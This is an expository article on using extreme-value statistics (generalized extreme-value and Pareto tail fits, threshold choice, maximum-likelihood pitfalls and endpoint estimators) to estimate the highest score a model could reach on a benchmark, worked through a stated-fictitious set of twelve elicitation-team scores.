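# Estimating the highest achievable AI benchmark score with extreme-value statistics

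## What is estimated, and from which scores

Extreme-value statistics studies the largest or smallest values of a random quantity, such as the highest flood in a century or the fastest race ever run. Its methods use the largest values on record to estimate the chance of still larger ones and, in some cases, the upper limit of the possible values. In AI evaluation, the quantity of interest is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model gets right. That score depends on the model and on how people use it, including the prompt, the tools they connect, and any extra training. An elicitation team adjusts these to try to get the highest score a given model can reach.

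Suppose that twelve elicitation teams have tested one model on a benchmark of 200 questions. The best team scored 78 percent, and someone has to judge how much higher a better attempt could go. The twelve scores, which are fictitious, are these (in percent):

52.0, 56.5, 59.0, 61.0, 62.5, 64.0, 65.5, 67.0, 68.5, 71.0, 73.5, 78.0

Each question is worth half a point, so the best team got 156 questions right and the weakest 104. Neighbouring scores are 1.5 points apart in the middle of the list and 4.5 points apart at the top. The larger gap could mean that scores above the current best of 78 are achievable, or that one team was unusually good or lucky.

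Better elicitation can raise a score greatly. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, note that an early report on a set of hacking exercises gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a success rate of at most 40 percent, and that a later team reached 92 percent after five weeks of work. They then held contests between teams. In the first, seven AI agents attempted 20 challenges. Four agents solved 19, one solved 18 and two solved 14. One of the four leading agents took about 500 hours to develop, and another took 17. Unlike in the twelve-team example, the agents did not all run on one model, but the contest raises the same question. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, concludes more generally that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only a testing configuration if it omits the elicitation method.

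### Three limits

"How much higher could it go?" has at least three answers, and they are easy to confuse.

The cap is the limit of the scoring scale, 100 percent. Nobody needs to estimate it.

The scoring ceiling is the score a perfect solver would get. It lies below 100 percent when answer keys or tests are wrong. For example, if six of 200 answer keys are wrong, a perfect solver would score 97 percent. The ceiling is a property of the benchmark, and finding it requires checking the questions.

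A team could elicit the model in many ways, each with some probability of being chosen and each leading to a score. Together, these probabilities and scores define a distribution of scores. The endpoint is the lowest value above which this distribution has no probability. It may well be 84 on a benchmark whose scoring ceiling is 97. Extreme-value methods estimate the endpoint, not the other two limits.

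People usually want to know the best score the model can attain by any means, and the endpoint equals that score only under certain assumptions. The most demanding is that the teams have some chance, however small, of coming arbitrarily close to the best method. A second contest that Petrov and Volkov describe shows how this assumption can fail. Their organisation, Palisade Research, entered three agents, which solved 2, 3 and 5 of 62 challenges, while an outside agent solved 20. Palisade's software could not properly interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required, and no statistical analysis of its three scores would have revealed this.

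Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, where they estimate the score of the best possible prompt. They break prompts into small fragments that each change the model's behaviour, collecting them from the web, a language model and an automatic prompt optimiser. They estimate how many fragments remain unseen from the number that turn up only once or twice, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from repeated catches. They then fit a curve to the values of the known fragments to estimate the likely values of the unseen ones. The search excludes changes of tone or persona, because these do not break up into fragments. They write that the resulting bound covers what their own sampling process has not yet drawn, but not what another process might find. An endpoint computed from team scores has the same restriction,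 and the further problem that nobody has documented how teams arrive at their methods.

Further attempts must also come from the same distribution as the first twelve, which is doubtful if teams differ in skill or learn from one another. And the score must reflect the method, not the luck of a particular run. If a model's answers vary from run to run, and every question has at least a tiny chance of a right answer, then a run could get all 200 right, so the endpoint of the observed scores is 100 whatever the method. The useful quantity is therefore the endpoint of the methods' average scores, which the observed scores measure with some noise. For a method that averages 75 percent, with luck independent from question to question, the noise has a standard deviation of up to three points.

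### From twelve scores to a distribution

A distribution function F gives, for every value x, the probability that a single attempt scores x or less. The endpoint, in the definition that Belzile, Dutang and colleagues (2022), in *A modeler's guide to extreme value software*, use, is

x* = sup{x : F(x) < 1},

the point at which F first reaches 1 (or infinity, if it never does). The simplest estimate of F counts scores. Nine of the twelve lie at or below 70, so F(70) is roughly 0.75. The same count gives F(78) = 1, which would make the best score so far the best score possible. Counting therefore cannot help above 78. As Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, point out, a region without data holds no information, and any guarantee about it needs an additional assumption. Extreme-value theory supplies a fairly mild one, about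 the form of F near its upper end.

The theory assumes that each team's score is drawn independently from the same distribution F, so knowing one team's score does not change the probabilities for another's. The scores sorted from lowest to highest are called order statistics. With n scores, X(n) is the largest and X(n−k) has k scores above it. Here n = 12, so X(12) is 78.0 and X(7), with five scores above it, is 65.5.

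Independence gives the distribution of the maximum at once. All n scores lie at or below x with probability F(x) multiplied by itself n times:

Pr{X(n) ≤ x} = F(x)ⁿ.

If one attempt in twenty would beat a score x, then F(x) = 0.95, and the chance that none of twelve teams beats it is 0.95¹², or 54 percent. The best of twelve attempts will therefore more often than not fall short of the top 5 percent of scores that the same population of teams could produce.

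As n grows, the maximum approaches the endpoint. Smith and Weissman remark in their draft textbook, *Extreme Values*, that this fact is not fundamentally important, because it holds for every distribution and doesn't show how fast the maximum approaches the endpoint. The useful results come from rescaling the maximum as n grows so that its distribution converges to a definite form.

### The two limit theorems

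Fisher and Tippett stated the first theorem in 1928, and Gnedenko proved it in 1943. Suppose that constants aₙ > 0 and bₙ exist such that the distribution of (X(n) − bₙ)/aₙ converges, as n grows, to something other than a single point. Then the limit must be a generalized extreme-value distribution (GEV), whose distribution function is

H(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }.

The location μ says where the distribution sits and the scale σ > 0 how wide it is. The shape ξ says how its upper tail behaves. The formula holds where the square bracket is positive, and for ξ = 0 it becomes exp{−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)}. When ξ is negative, the bracket shrinks to zero as x rises, and it gets there at

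endpoint = μ − σ/ξ.

Since ξ is negative, this lies above μ. The theorem is the counterpart for maxima of the central limit theorem for averages. Whatever the form of F, any limit must belong to a single family. A limit need not exist, however, and Smith and Weissman give examples where none does.

To use the GEV, one divides the data into blocks and takes the maximum of each. Flood records suit this well because years are natural blocks. Smith and Weissman rework 92 annual flood maxima from Hartford, Connecticut, covering 1843 to 1934, which the meteorologist A. F. Jenkinson had first analysed by hand. The fit has μ = 19.68 feet, σ = 3.479 and ξ = −0.2575. The estimated endpoint is therefore 19.68 + 3.479/0.2575, or about 33.2 feet, while the highest flood on record is 30 feet. Twelve benchmark scores are far too few for this method, because blocks of four would leave only three maxima from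 which to estimate three parameters.

The second theorem wastes less. Choose a high threshold u, keep every score above it, and look at the amounts y by which those scores exceed u. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, introduced a method of inference on this basis, under a condition that holds for all common continuous distributions. As u rises towards the endpoint of F, the distribution of the excesses, suitably rescaled, approaches a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

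G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), for y > 0,

or 1 − exp(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. For negative ξ the excesses cannot go beyond −σ/ξ, and so

endpoint = u − σ/ξ.

The shape ξ is the same in both theorems, but the scales differ. The GPD scale equals σ + ξ(u − μ), where μ and σ are the GEV parameters. Substituting this into the second endpoint formula cancels u and leaves μ − σ/ξ, so both methods estimate the same endpoint.

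Fitting a GPD to the scores above a threshold is called peaks over threshold. The threshold is often one of the order statistics. With u = X(7) = 65.5, five scores exceed the threshold, by 1.5, 3.0, 5.5, 8.0 and 12.5 points. Both theorems hold exactly only in the limit, so they are approximations at any actual threshold. They also assume a fairly smooth F, whereas scores on 200 questions move in steps of half a point.

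### What the shape means

The shape is easiest to understand from distributions with a known endpoint. The uniform distribution, in which every score between 0 and some endpoint E is equally likely, has shape −1. A score above u is then equally likely to lie anywhere between u and E, which is a GPD with ξ = −1 and σ = E − u. The endpoint formula gives u + (E − u) = E.

Most methods of elicitation are probably not as good at getting close to the limit as that. The Beta(a, b) distribution, which lives between 0 and 1 and can be stretched to any other interval, allows for this. Close to its endpoint, the probability of landing within a distance t of the end is proportional to t raised to the power b, and Smith and Weissman derive from this a shape of −1/b. The parameter a affects the lower end and leaves the shape alone. The uniform distribution is Beta(1, 1). For larger b the tail thins out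 long before it ends, and the consequences for someone who sees only the best of a dozen attempts are drastic. The following figures are for Beta(1, b) stretched to run from 0 to an endpoint E:

| b | Shape ξ | Halving the distance to E divides the chance of a higher score by | Median best of 12, as a share of E | Attempts needed for an even chance of a score within a tenth of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
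| 1 | −1 | 2 | 94% | 7 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 4 | 76% | 69 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 16 | 51% | about 6,900 |
| 10 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 25% | about 7 billion |

When the shape parameter is −1, the best score so far is a decent estimate of the endpoint. At −0.25, the endpoint still exists, but typical attempts score well below it, so it has to be estimated from the curvature of the tail. At −0.1, the endpoint exists mathematically but is of little use for planning the next hundred attempts.

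The normal distribution, or bell curve, has ξ = 0 and no endpoint, so it cannot describe percentages exactly. With the mean and standard deviation of the twelve scores (64.9 and 7.3), it assigns a probability of about one in a million to scores above 100, which are impossible. That error is harmless for most purposes, so a distribution with no endpoint can still reasonably describe the range of scores that teams will ever reach.

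A negative fitted shape is weak evidence about where a distribution ends, because distributions with no endpoint can also produce one. Smith and Weissman show that the GEV that best approximates the maximum of many normal draws has a slightly negative shape, and therefore a finite endpoint, although the normal distribution has none. For the largest of 1,000 draws, their formula gives a shape of about −0.10. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) describe the same effect for a standard model of human lifetimes in *Is there a cap on longevity?* The model has no upper limit, but a GPD fitted above a moderate threshold ends at a finite age. The fitted shape moves towards zero as the threshold rises.

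### Why the cap does not settle the matter

A percentage cannot exceed 100, so F(100) = 1 and the distribution of scores has an endpoint at or below 100. The shape ξ must therefore be negative or zero, because a positive shape implies a tail that never ends. Fraga Alves and Neves (2013), in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*, study distributions that have a finite endpoint and a shape of exactly zero. In one such case, the chance of landing within a distance d of the endpoint is exp(−1/d). Halving d squares this chance, so it falls faster than any power of d as d approaches zero.

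Short-tailed distributions, which have a negative shape parameter ξ, are still the usual model for bounded quantities, and sometimes the data clearly support them. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) fits a GPD to similarity scores from a neural network, which have a fixed maximum, and finds ξ = −0.39. The model with ξ = 0 fits the upper tail badly and assigns probability to scores above the maximum. But *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) reports that classical estimators often fail to return a negative shape for bounded errors, and proposes an estimator that always does.

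Even a shape known to be negative leaves the endpoint wide open. Take the threshold of 65.5 again and set σ to 7 points, purely for the sake of the arithmetic. The endpoint is then 65.5 + 7/|ξ|. It must not exceed 100, which requires ξ to be −0.20 or lower. It must not fall below 78, since a team has scored that, and so ξ must be −0.56 or higher. Every shape in between is admissible:

- ξ = −0.5 puts the endpoint at 79.5.
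- ξ = −0.4 puts it at 83.0.
- ξ = −0.3 puts it at 88.8.
- ξ = −0.25 puts it at 93.5.

Even without statistics, we know that the highest achievable score lies between 78, the best score so far, and 100, the cap. Narrowing that range requires information about ξ and σ, and the five excesses above the threshold provide only a little.

### Five views and what divides them

One approach is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to the highest scores and use its upper limit, or endpoint, as the estimate of the highest achievable score. *A general estimator for the right endpoint* (2014) compares this approach with estimators calculated directly from the top order statistics. The formula of Fraga Alves and Neves, for instance, adds a weighted average of gaps between lower scores to the largest score, so the estimate can never fall below the best score observed. Another approach derives the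 shape of the distribution from a theory of how scores arise, which leaves less to estimate from the data. A Bayesian approach starts with a prior, a probability distribution over plausible parameter values, and updates it using the scores. The last approach forecasts the results of further attempts instead of estimating the endpoint. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this for rare outputs of language models by fitting a straight line to the ten highest values in a test and extending it to far larger numbers of queries. For team scores, the corresponding figure is a return level, the score that is exceeded on average once in a stated number of further attempts.

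These views differ first on how much can be inferred from a dozen scores. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) cautions that estimates of a negative shape may be unstable in small samples, *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) raises a similar concern, and Spangher and colleagues report that their attempt to fit a tail to the largest fragment values degenerated. The views also differ on how much the cap, tied scores and faulty answer keys distort a fit, and on whether the work of different teams forms one stable distribution. In fields such as athletics, later results have tested published estimates of limits.

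## Fitting a tail model and reading off where it ends

Nobody knows the distribution of scores that elicitation teams produce, and twelve scores are too few to determine it. However, *Calibration of the Pareto and related distributions* (2019) concludes from the limit theorems that a GPD can model the excesses over a high enough threshold almost regardless of the full distribution. If the fitted ξ is negative, the endpoint can be calculated from the fitted parameters.

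A tail model uses only the scores nearest the limit. Fitting a Beta or normal distribution to all twelve scores instead would require a stronger assumption, that one formula describes the scores of both weak and strong teams. The middle of the list would largely determine that fit, so the estimated endpoint would be in the right place only if the assumption held.

Most of the risk lies in deciding what counts as "high enough". The theorem guarantees that some suitable number of top values exists, but *Extreme Binary Classification* points out that choosing that number in practice is not straightforward.

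### Block maxima

Fitting a GEV to annual maxima is the earliest statistical method in extreme-value statistics, as Bücher and Segers note in *On the maximum likelihood estimator for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution* (2016). For benchmark scores, the natural equivalent of a year is a team. Suppose each of the twelve teams made 50 submissions and reported only its best. Each team's submissions then form one block, and the analyst fits a GEV to the twelve maxima.

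Teams rarely submit equally often. If H(x) is the distribution function of one team's maximum score, then a team that makes m times as many submissions has the distribution function H(x)ᵐ. When H is a GEV with negative shape, raising it to the power m changes the location and the scale but not the shape or the endpoint. The distance from the location to the endpoint is multiplied by m^ξ, so with ξ = −0.5 a team that submits four times as often has half the distance. An analyst who knows how many submissions each team made can build this into the fit, which avoids mistaking differences in effort for spread in the scores.

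A harder problem is that one team's submissions are often variants of a single method. Fifty submissions may be equivalent to only a few independent attempts, but the GEV approximation requires many.

Engineers have cleaner blocks to work with, such as individual heat exchanger tubes. *A Bayesian block maxima over threshold approach applied to corrosion assessment* (2025) analyses the deepest corrosion in each of 367 tubes, but even there it relies mainly on the larger maxima. It raises a threshold until the estimated shape settles, which leaves 210 tubes above it, and uses little more about the others than the fact that they fall below. Twelve team maxima are too few to select from in this way.

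### Peaks over threshold

The block maxima method discards a lot of data, including second-best submissions that may beat another team's best. Peaks over threshold keeps every score above a threshold u. A high u leaves few scores, which makes the estimates erratic, while a low u includes mediocre scores that provide little information about the limit.

The GPD has a property that helps with the choice. If the excesses over u follow a GPD with shape ξ and scale σ, then the excesses over any higher threshold v also follow a GPD, with the same shape and with scale σ + ξ(v − u). Putting the new scale into the endpoint formula gives the old endpoint again. An analyst can therefore fit the model at several thresholds and look for a range in which the shape and the endpoint hold steady. The mean excess offers a similar check. Over a threshold v it equals

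[σ + ξ(v − u)] / (1 − ξ),

which for negative ξ falls in a straight line as v rises and reaches zero at the endpoint.

Such checks are weaker than they look. Estimates from neighbouring thresholds agree partly because they share most of their data, so their agreement doesn't show that the model fits. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and find none entirely satisfactory. There is usually no correct threshold to find, because the distribution changes gradually towards its limiting form. Belzile and Davison also recommend having at least 20 or so scores above the threshold, whatever the sample size, which is more than the twelve teams supply in total.

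Their main example, 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Methods that fit a GPD picked thresholds from 13.6 to 53.1 millimetres, with 663 values above the lowest and 34 above the highest. The estimated shape ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but the rainfall expected once in a hundred years ranged only from 108 to 125 millimetres. Errors in the scale and the shape partly cancel in a return level like this. They cancel less in an endpoint, because its formula divides by the shape.

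Another way to judge a threshold is by its predictions. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (de Vilmarest and Wintenberger, 2025) describes the winning entry in a contest to estimate how often extreme rainfall occurs in 50 runs of a climate model, given only four of the runs. The winners' procedure predicts the largest observed values one after another, and an imaginary gambler bets on whether the next prediction will be too high or too low. They chose the threshold at which the gambler wins least. They also fixed ξ at zero, because extrapolation is so sensitive to its estimate. This was sensible for forecasting rain, but a GPD with ξ = 0 has no endpoint, so estimating an endpoint requires estimating ξ.

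### The twelve scores by the method of moments

The simplest way to fit a GPD is to match its mean and variance to those of the excesses. *Noniterative Likelihood-Derived Estimation through Auxiliary Estimating Equations* (2021) gives the two formulas, which hold for ξ below one half:

mean = σ/(1 − ξ), variance = σ²/[(1 − ξ)²(1 − 2ξ)].

Dividing the squared mean by the variance leaves 1 − 2ξ. With m and s² for the mean and variance of the observed excesses, the estimates are therefore

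ξ = ½(1 − m²/s²) and σ = ½m(1 + m²/s²).

Six of the twelve scores exceed 64, by 1.5, 3.0, 4.5, 7.0, 9.5 and 14.0 points. Their mean is 6.58 and their variance, with a divisor of five, is 21.34, so m²/s² is 2.03. This gives ξ = −0.52 and σ = 9.98, and the fitted tail ends 19.4 points above the threshold, at 83.4. The same calculation at other thresholds gives:

| Threshold | Scores above it | Mean excess | ξ | σ | Endpoint |
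|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56.5 | 10 | 10.50 | −1.09 | 21.9 | 76.7 |
| 59 | 9 | 8.89 | −0.81 | 16.1 | 78.9 |
| 61 | 8 | 7.75 | −0.62 | 12.5 | 81.3 |
| 64 | 6 | 6.58 | −0.52 | 10.0 | 83.4 |
| 67 | 4 | 5.75 | −0.51 | 8.7 | 84.1 |
| 68.5 | 3 | 5.67 | −0.78 | 10.1 | 81.5 |

The fitted endpoint in the first row is impossible, since a team has already scored 78. The two moment formulas don't rule this out, so anyone who uses them has to check that the endpoint is above the best score.

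The estimated endpoint moves by less than three points between thresholds of 61 and 67, mostly because the four best scores enter all three fits. The mean excess gives a similar endpoint. It falls from 7.75 to 5.75 as the threshold rises by six points, and a straight line through those two values reaches zero at 84.25. An analyst might reasonably report an endpoint of about 83, but refitting without the 78 moves the result by several points.

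### The r largest values in each block

A third version of the method lies between the other two. Instead of one maximum per block it takes the r largest values, for example each team's three best submissions. *Automated Selection of r for the r Largest Order Statistics Approach* (2016) presents it as an extension of block maxima that may use more of the available information. For the values x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xᵣ in one block, write t(x) for [1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ). Their joint density is then

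exp{−t(xᵣ)} multiplied by t(xⱼ)^(1+ξ)/σ for each j from 1 to r.

The exponential accounts for the absence of any further value above xᵣ, and the other factors account for the positions of the r values. When r = 1, the formula becomes the GEV density. The quantiles match those of the GEV for any r (documentation of the software package *evgmrf*, 2026), so the endpoint is again μ − σ/ξ.

Choosing r is difficult for the same reason as choosing a threshold. Using more values per block makes the estimates less variable, but the lower values may not follow the limiting model. *Automated Selection* proposes tests for this. One compares the model for r values with the model for r − 1 to check for evidence that the last value added departs from the limiting model.

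Analysts of marathon times have used this model, with years as blocks. It would suit a benchmark on which many teams each publish several independent attempts. If a team's three best submissions share most of their code, the second and third add little information. If all twelve teams form a single block, the model has no advantage over peaks over threshold, because, given the lowest of the r values, the amounts by which the others exceed it follow a GPD, and the extra parameter μ adds no information about the endpoint.

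### Why maximum likelihood misbehaves

Statisticians usually prefer maximum likelihood to the method of moments. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that give the observed data the highest probability density under the model. This density, called the likelihood, changes smoothly with the parameters in most models, which gives the estimates their good properties in large samples.

Tail models with an endpoint break this condition, because the parameters determine which scores are possible. Moving the endpoint from just above an observed score to just below it makes the likelihood zero. Bücher and Segers show that the standard proofs then fail because some parameter values arbitrarily close to the true ones rule out scores that can occur.

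How much harm this does depends on the shape. Write E for the distance from the threshold to the endpoint. The density of a GPD at an excess y is then

(1/σ)(1 − y/E)^(−1/ξ − 1).

For ξ = −0.25, the exponent is 3 and the density falls gradually to zero as y approaches E. For ξ = −0.5, the exponent is 1 and the density falls to zero linearly. For ξ = −1, the exponent is 0, which gives a uniform distribution whose density drops abruptly to zero at the endpoint. Below −1, the exponent is negative and the density rises to infinity at the endpoint. Moving the endpoint closer to the largest score from above then increases the density at that score, and the likelihood of the whole sample, without limit.

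Richard Smith worked out the consequences in 1985, and *Indirect Statistical Inference with Guaranteed Necessity and Sufficiency* (2025) restates them. For ξ above −0.5, maximum likelihood has its usual properties. Between −1 and −0.5, it generally gives an estimate, but the standard theory no longer describes the estimate's errors. Below −1, it is unlikely to give an estimate at all. Tails in the middle range stop more abruptly than those with ξ above −0.5, which makes their endpoints easier to estimate. According to Wong and Li (2006), in *A note on the estimation of extreme value distributions*, the error in the endpoint there shrinks in proportion to n^ξ, which is faster than the usual 1/√n.

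Bücher and Segers argue that Smith's proof has a gap that is hard to repair, and that they were the first to prove the standard result for the GEV properly, for shapes above −0.5. Zhang and Shaby (2020), in *Uniqueness and global optimality of the maximum likelihood estimator*, prove that the GEV estimate is a unique global maximum. Any such result must exclude shapes below −1, where the likelihood has no maximum.

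These large-sample results offer limited reassurance when there are only a dozen scores. Belzile and Davison point out that the GPD likelihood always becomes infinite as the endpoint approaches the largest observation, whatever the true shape. With enough data from a moderate tail, the likelihood also has an ordinary peak at a sensible endpoint, which is the one software finds. With little data, there may be no such peak.

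The likelihood for the twelve scores has no local maximum. For the six excesses over 64, if we fix the endpoint and choose the best-fitting shape, the log-likelihood is −16.9 for an endpoint of 100, −16.6 for 84, −16.3 for 80, −16.0 for 78.5 and −15.7 for 78.1. It then grows without limit as the endpoint approaches 78, the current best score. Thresholds of 61 and 67 give the same pattern. If shapes below −1 are excluded, the best fit is a uniform distribution that ends at exactly 78. Either way, maximum likelihood implies that the current best score can't be beaten.

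The scores also provide little evidence for distinguishing between possible endpoints. Before the likelihood starts to grow without bound, the log-likelihoods for endpoints of 80 and 100 differ by about 0.65, so the data are only about twice as probable with an endpoint of 80 as with one of 100.

This also happens with real data. Spangher and colleagues tried to estimate the endpoint of language-model benchmark scores with extreme-value methods, but gave up because the fitted tail ended at the highest observed score on every benchmark.

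### Estimators that avoid the problem

The usual alternatives to maximum likelihood are the method of moments and probability-weighted moments, both of which *Characterization based Goodness-of-Fit for Generalized Pareto Distribution* (2025) lists as standard. Probability-weighted moments replace the variance with a weighted average of the excesses, in which the smallest excess has weight 1 and the largest has weight 0. A single outstanding score has less influence because the method doesn't square the excesses. *permApprox* (2026), a framework for approximating the p-values of statistical tests, compares several other methods under a constraint on where the fitted distribution may end. One combines likelihood with moments to make the fit more stable in small samples, and another aims to handle bounded tails better.

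Maximum product of spacings avoids the problem of an unbounded likelihood. The n observed values divide the range of a fitted distribution into n + 1 intervals, each with some probability under the fit. If the model is right, these probabilities should be roughly equal, so the method chooses the parameters that maximize their product. No probability can exceed 1, so the product is bounded. *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016) gives this as the method's advantage over maximum likelihood. The last interval runs from the largest score to the endpoint, so an endpoint at the largest score would make that interval's probability zero, and the product zero as well.

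Wong and Li tested the method on 10,000 simulated samples for each of several shapes and sample sizes. With ten draws from a GEV of shape −0.2, the median estimate was −0.20 by spacings and −0.43 by maximum likelihood. With ten draws from a GPD, maximum likelihood gave absurd estimates (above 100 in absolute value) in 2.5 percent of samples at a shape of −0.2 and 3.6 percent at −1, while spacings never did. Even so, the spacings estimate for the GPD of shape −0.2 missed the true shape by 0.55 on average, more than twice the size of the shape itself. Probability-weighted moments had smaller errors than spacings for the GEV at −0.2, but at −1 they were badly biased, with a median estimate of −0.59.

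All four methods can be applied to the six scores above 64:

| Method | ξ | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, with ξ no lower than −1 | −1 | 78.0 |
| Method of moments | −0.52 | 83.4 |
| Probability-weighted moments | −0.34 | 90.1 |
| Maximum product of spacings | −0.24 | about 102 |

The endpoint estimates cover the whole range from the best score so far to the cap, and the last one is above the cap. Moving the threshold from 61 to 67 changed the moment estimate by less than three points, while changing the method at a single threshold changed the endpoint by 24. Reporting one endpoint with a threshold-stability check but no second method would therefore leave out most of the uncertainty.

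Other estimators build in the knowledge that the shape is negative. The one in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* starts from a separate estimate of the endpoint, x*, which it computes from the order statistics. With k values above the threshold X(n−k), the shape is then the average of

log{1 − [X(n−j) − X(n−k)]/[x* − X(n−k)]}

over j from 0 to k − 1. If x* lies above the largest value, each term is the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1, so the average must be negative.

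This guarantees the right sign but does not help locate the endpoint, because the formula gives a matching shape for any endpoint supplied. For the five scores above 65.5, the shape is −0.72 for an endpoint of 80, −0.46 for 84 and −0.20 for 100.

The paper's own test had far more data. It used the errors of a neural network trained to price American put options, which are contracts to sell a stock at a fixed price. There were 100 test sets of 100,000 errors each, and the estimator used the largest 270 in each set. It gave accurate probabilities for errors that occur between 0.25 percent and 0.01 percent of the time. For rarer errors the probabilities became unreliable, which the paper attributes to uncertainty about the endpoint. About ten errors in each set are that rare, so the estimates were already unreliable within the range of the data.

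### A fit to a capped AI quantity

Tail models can work well on bounded AI measurements when data are plentiful. *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, for example, fits a tail model with shape −0.39 to cosine similarities between the vectors that a network produces from images. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors agree, with 1 as the maximum. The tail consists of pairs of different images to which the network gives similar vectors. The fitted density drops to zero at the maximum, and the fitted quantiles lie close to the observed ones.

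That fit pools comparisons from many images, and the paper warns against assuming that each image behaves the same way. A further test compared each image view with 511 candidates. It blended two similarity scales, an ordinary one and one that measures how far each similarity falls short of 1, and fitted their weights to the data. Across three image collections and two network sizes, the second scale's weight was between 0.33 and 0.50. Evidently, only some images had competitors clustered near the maximum. A pooled tail of team scores could likewise look short without describing any one team's prospects.

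The comparison with team scores is generous in two other ways. The maximum similarity is known to be 1, so the fit only needed to match a known endpoint. And a shape of −0.39 lies in the range where maximum likelihood has its usual properties, whereas the moment fits to the twelve scores all give shapes below −0.5.

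## Estimating the endpoint from the largest scores directly

With the threshold at 64, four ways of fitting the same model give endpoint estimates from 78 to 102. Some statisticians avoid the full fit because the limit theorems describe only the far tail. They assume no more than the theorems do and use an explicit formula to estimate the endpoint from a few order statistics. These methods don't require maximising a likelihood, and one doesn't require estimating the shape parameter either.

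### The best score so far

The simplest estimator is the sample maximum, here 78. It is always too low, because no score can lie above the endpoint. For n scores spread uniformly between 0 and an endpoint E, the maximum is on average n/(n + 1) times E, or 92 percent of E with twelve scores. *Extreme Binary Classification* cites this textbook result to motivate going beyond the observed range.

How fast the gap between the best score and the endpoint closes depends on the shape parameter ξ. The chance of a score higher than the best of n is typically about 1/n. In a short tail, that chance is proportional to the gap raised to the power 1/|ξ|, as in the Beta example, so the typical gap is proportional to n^ξ. Starting from twelve teams, halving the gap takes a total of 24 teams if ξ = −1, but 192 if ξ = −0.25.

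The maximum is still hard to improve on when the tail is very short. An estimator that uses the top k scores to estimate the shape ξ and scale σ of the tail above the threshold has an error of roughly σ/√k. *A general estimator for the right endpoint* proves, as part of its main theorem, that the maximum misses the endpoint by roughly σk^ξ. If ξ is below −0.5, the maximum's error shrinks faster as k grows. With k = 100 and ξ = −1, the maximum misses by about a hundredth of σ and the estimator by about a tenth, so estimating the shape and scale mostly adds noise. With ξ = −0.25, the maximum misses by about a third of σ or more, so another estimator has plenty of room to do better.

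So whether to look beyond the maximum depends on whether ξ lies above or below −0.5, and the fits to the twelve scores gave values on both sides. (If some theory supplied the shape, the same result would turn the maximum into an interval for the endpoint.)

### The moment estimator

Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan published the moment estimator in 1989. It remains a standard choice, and *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (2025) builds on it to estimate the limits of sprinting. Take the logarithm of each of the top k scores and subtract the logarithm of the threshold X(n−k). Let M₁ be the average of these differences and M₂ the average of their squares, and set

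V = ½ / (1 − M₁²/M₂).

The estimates are then

ξ = M₁ + 1 − V and endpoint = X(n−k) · (1 − M₁V/ξ).

For excesses that follow a GPD, the squared mean divided by the mean square is (1 − 2ξ)/(2 − 2ξ). Putting this ratio into the definition of V gives 1 − ξ, so 1 − V estimates the shape when it is negative. The formula adds M₁ to handle positive shapes, and in short tails this term shrinks to zero as the threshold approaches the endpoint. The product X(n−k)M₁V estimates the scale, so the endpoint is again the threshold minus the scale divided by the shape.

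For the top five scores, M₁ is 0.0876 and V is 1.83, which give a shape of −0.74 and an endpoint of 79.7. For the top three, the shape is −1.48 and the endpoint is 77.8, which one team has already beaten. This can happen because the formula doesn't require the estimated endpoint to be at least as high as the best observed score. Fraga Alves and Neves complain that the usual estimators for short tails often give endpoints below the best observed value.

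The obvious repair is to report the maximum whenever the formula falls below it. Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana (2011) do this in *Statistics of Extremes in Athletics*. They estimate the scale slightly differently, which gives 79.0 for the top five scores. They tested several such estimators on simulated samples of 100 to 5,000 draws, with shapes of −0.1 and −0.3. Even with the repair, they found the endpoint estimates "quite erratic" and called for better methods. Their athletics data have much in common with team scores, since each athlete contributes only a personal best. When they fitted a GEV to these marks and applied the same repair, the estimated limits for the men's indoor 60-metre hurdles and long jump equalled the best marks on record, although each event had more than 300 athletes.

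The moment estimate is fragile with a dozen scores. At a threshold of 64 it gives 79.3, while the method of moments in the previous section gave 83.4, although both use the mean and spread of the same six excesses. The logarithms account for less than half a point of the difference. The rest, about 3.6 points, comes from dividing the squared deviations by six in one case and by five in the other, a choice statisticians normally treat as a technicality.

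### An estimator that needs no shape

Fraga Alves and Neves derived their estimator for distributions with a finite endpoint and a shape of exactly zero, where dividing by an estimated shape makes no sense. *A general estimator for the right endpoint* extends it to negative shapes. The formula is

endpoint = X(n) + Σ aᵢ [X(n−k) − X(n−k−i)], with aᵢ = log[(k + i + 1)/(k + i)] / log 2,

where i runs from 0 to k − 1. The weights aᵢ are positive and add up to 1. With k = 1 the estimate equals the maximum, and with a larger k it cannot fall below it.

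The estimate depends on a weighted average of k scores, starting at X(n−k) and going down. It equals X(n−k) plus the distance between that average and the best score. For k = 4, the scores are 67, 65.5, 64 and 62.5, and their weighted average is 65.1. The best score is 12.9 points above this average, so the estimate is 67 + 12.9 = 79.9.

| k | Moment estimator | General endpoint estimator |
|---|---|---|
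| 3 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| 4 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| 5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| 6 | 79.3 | 82.1 |

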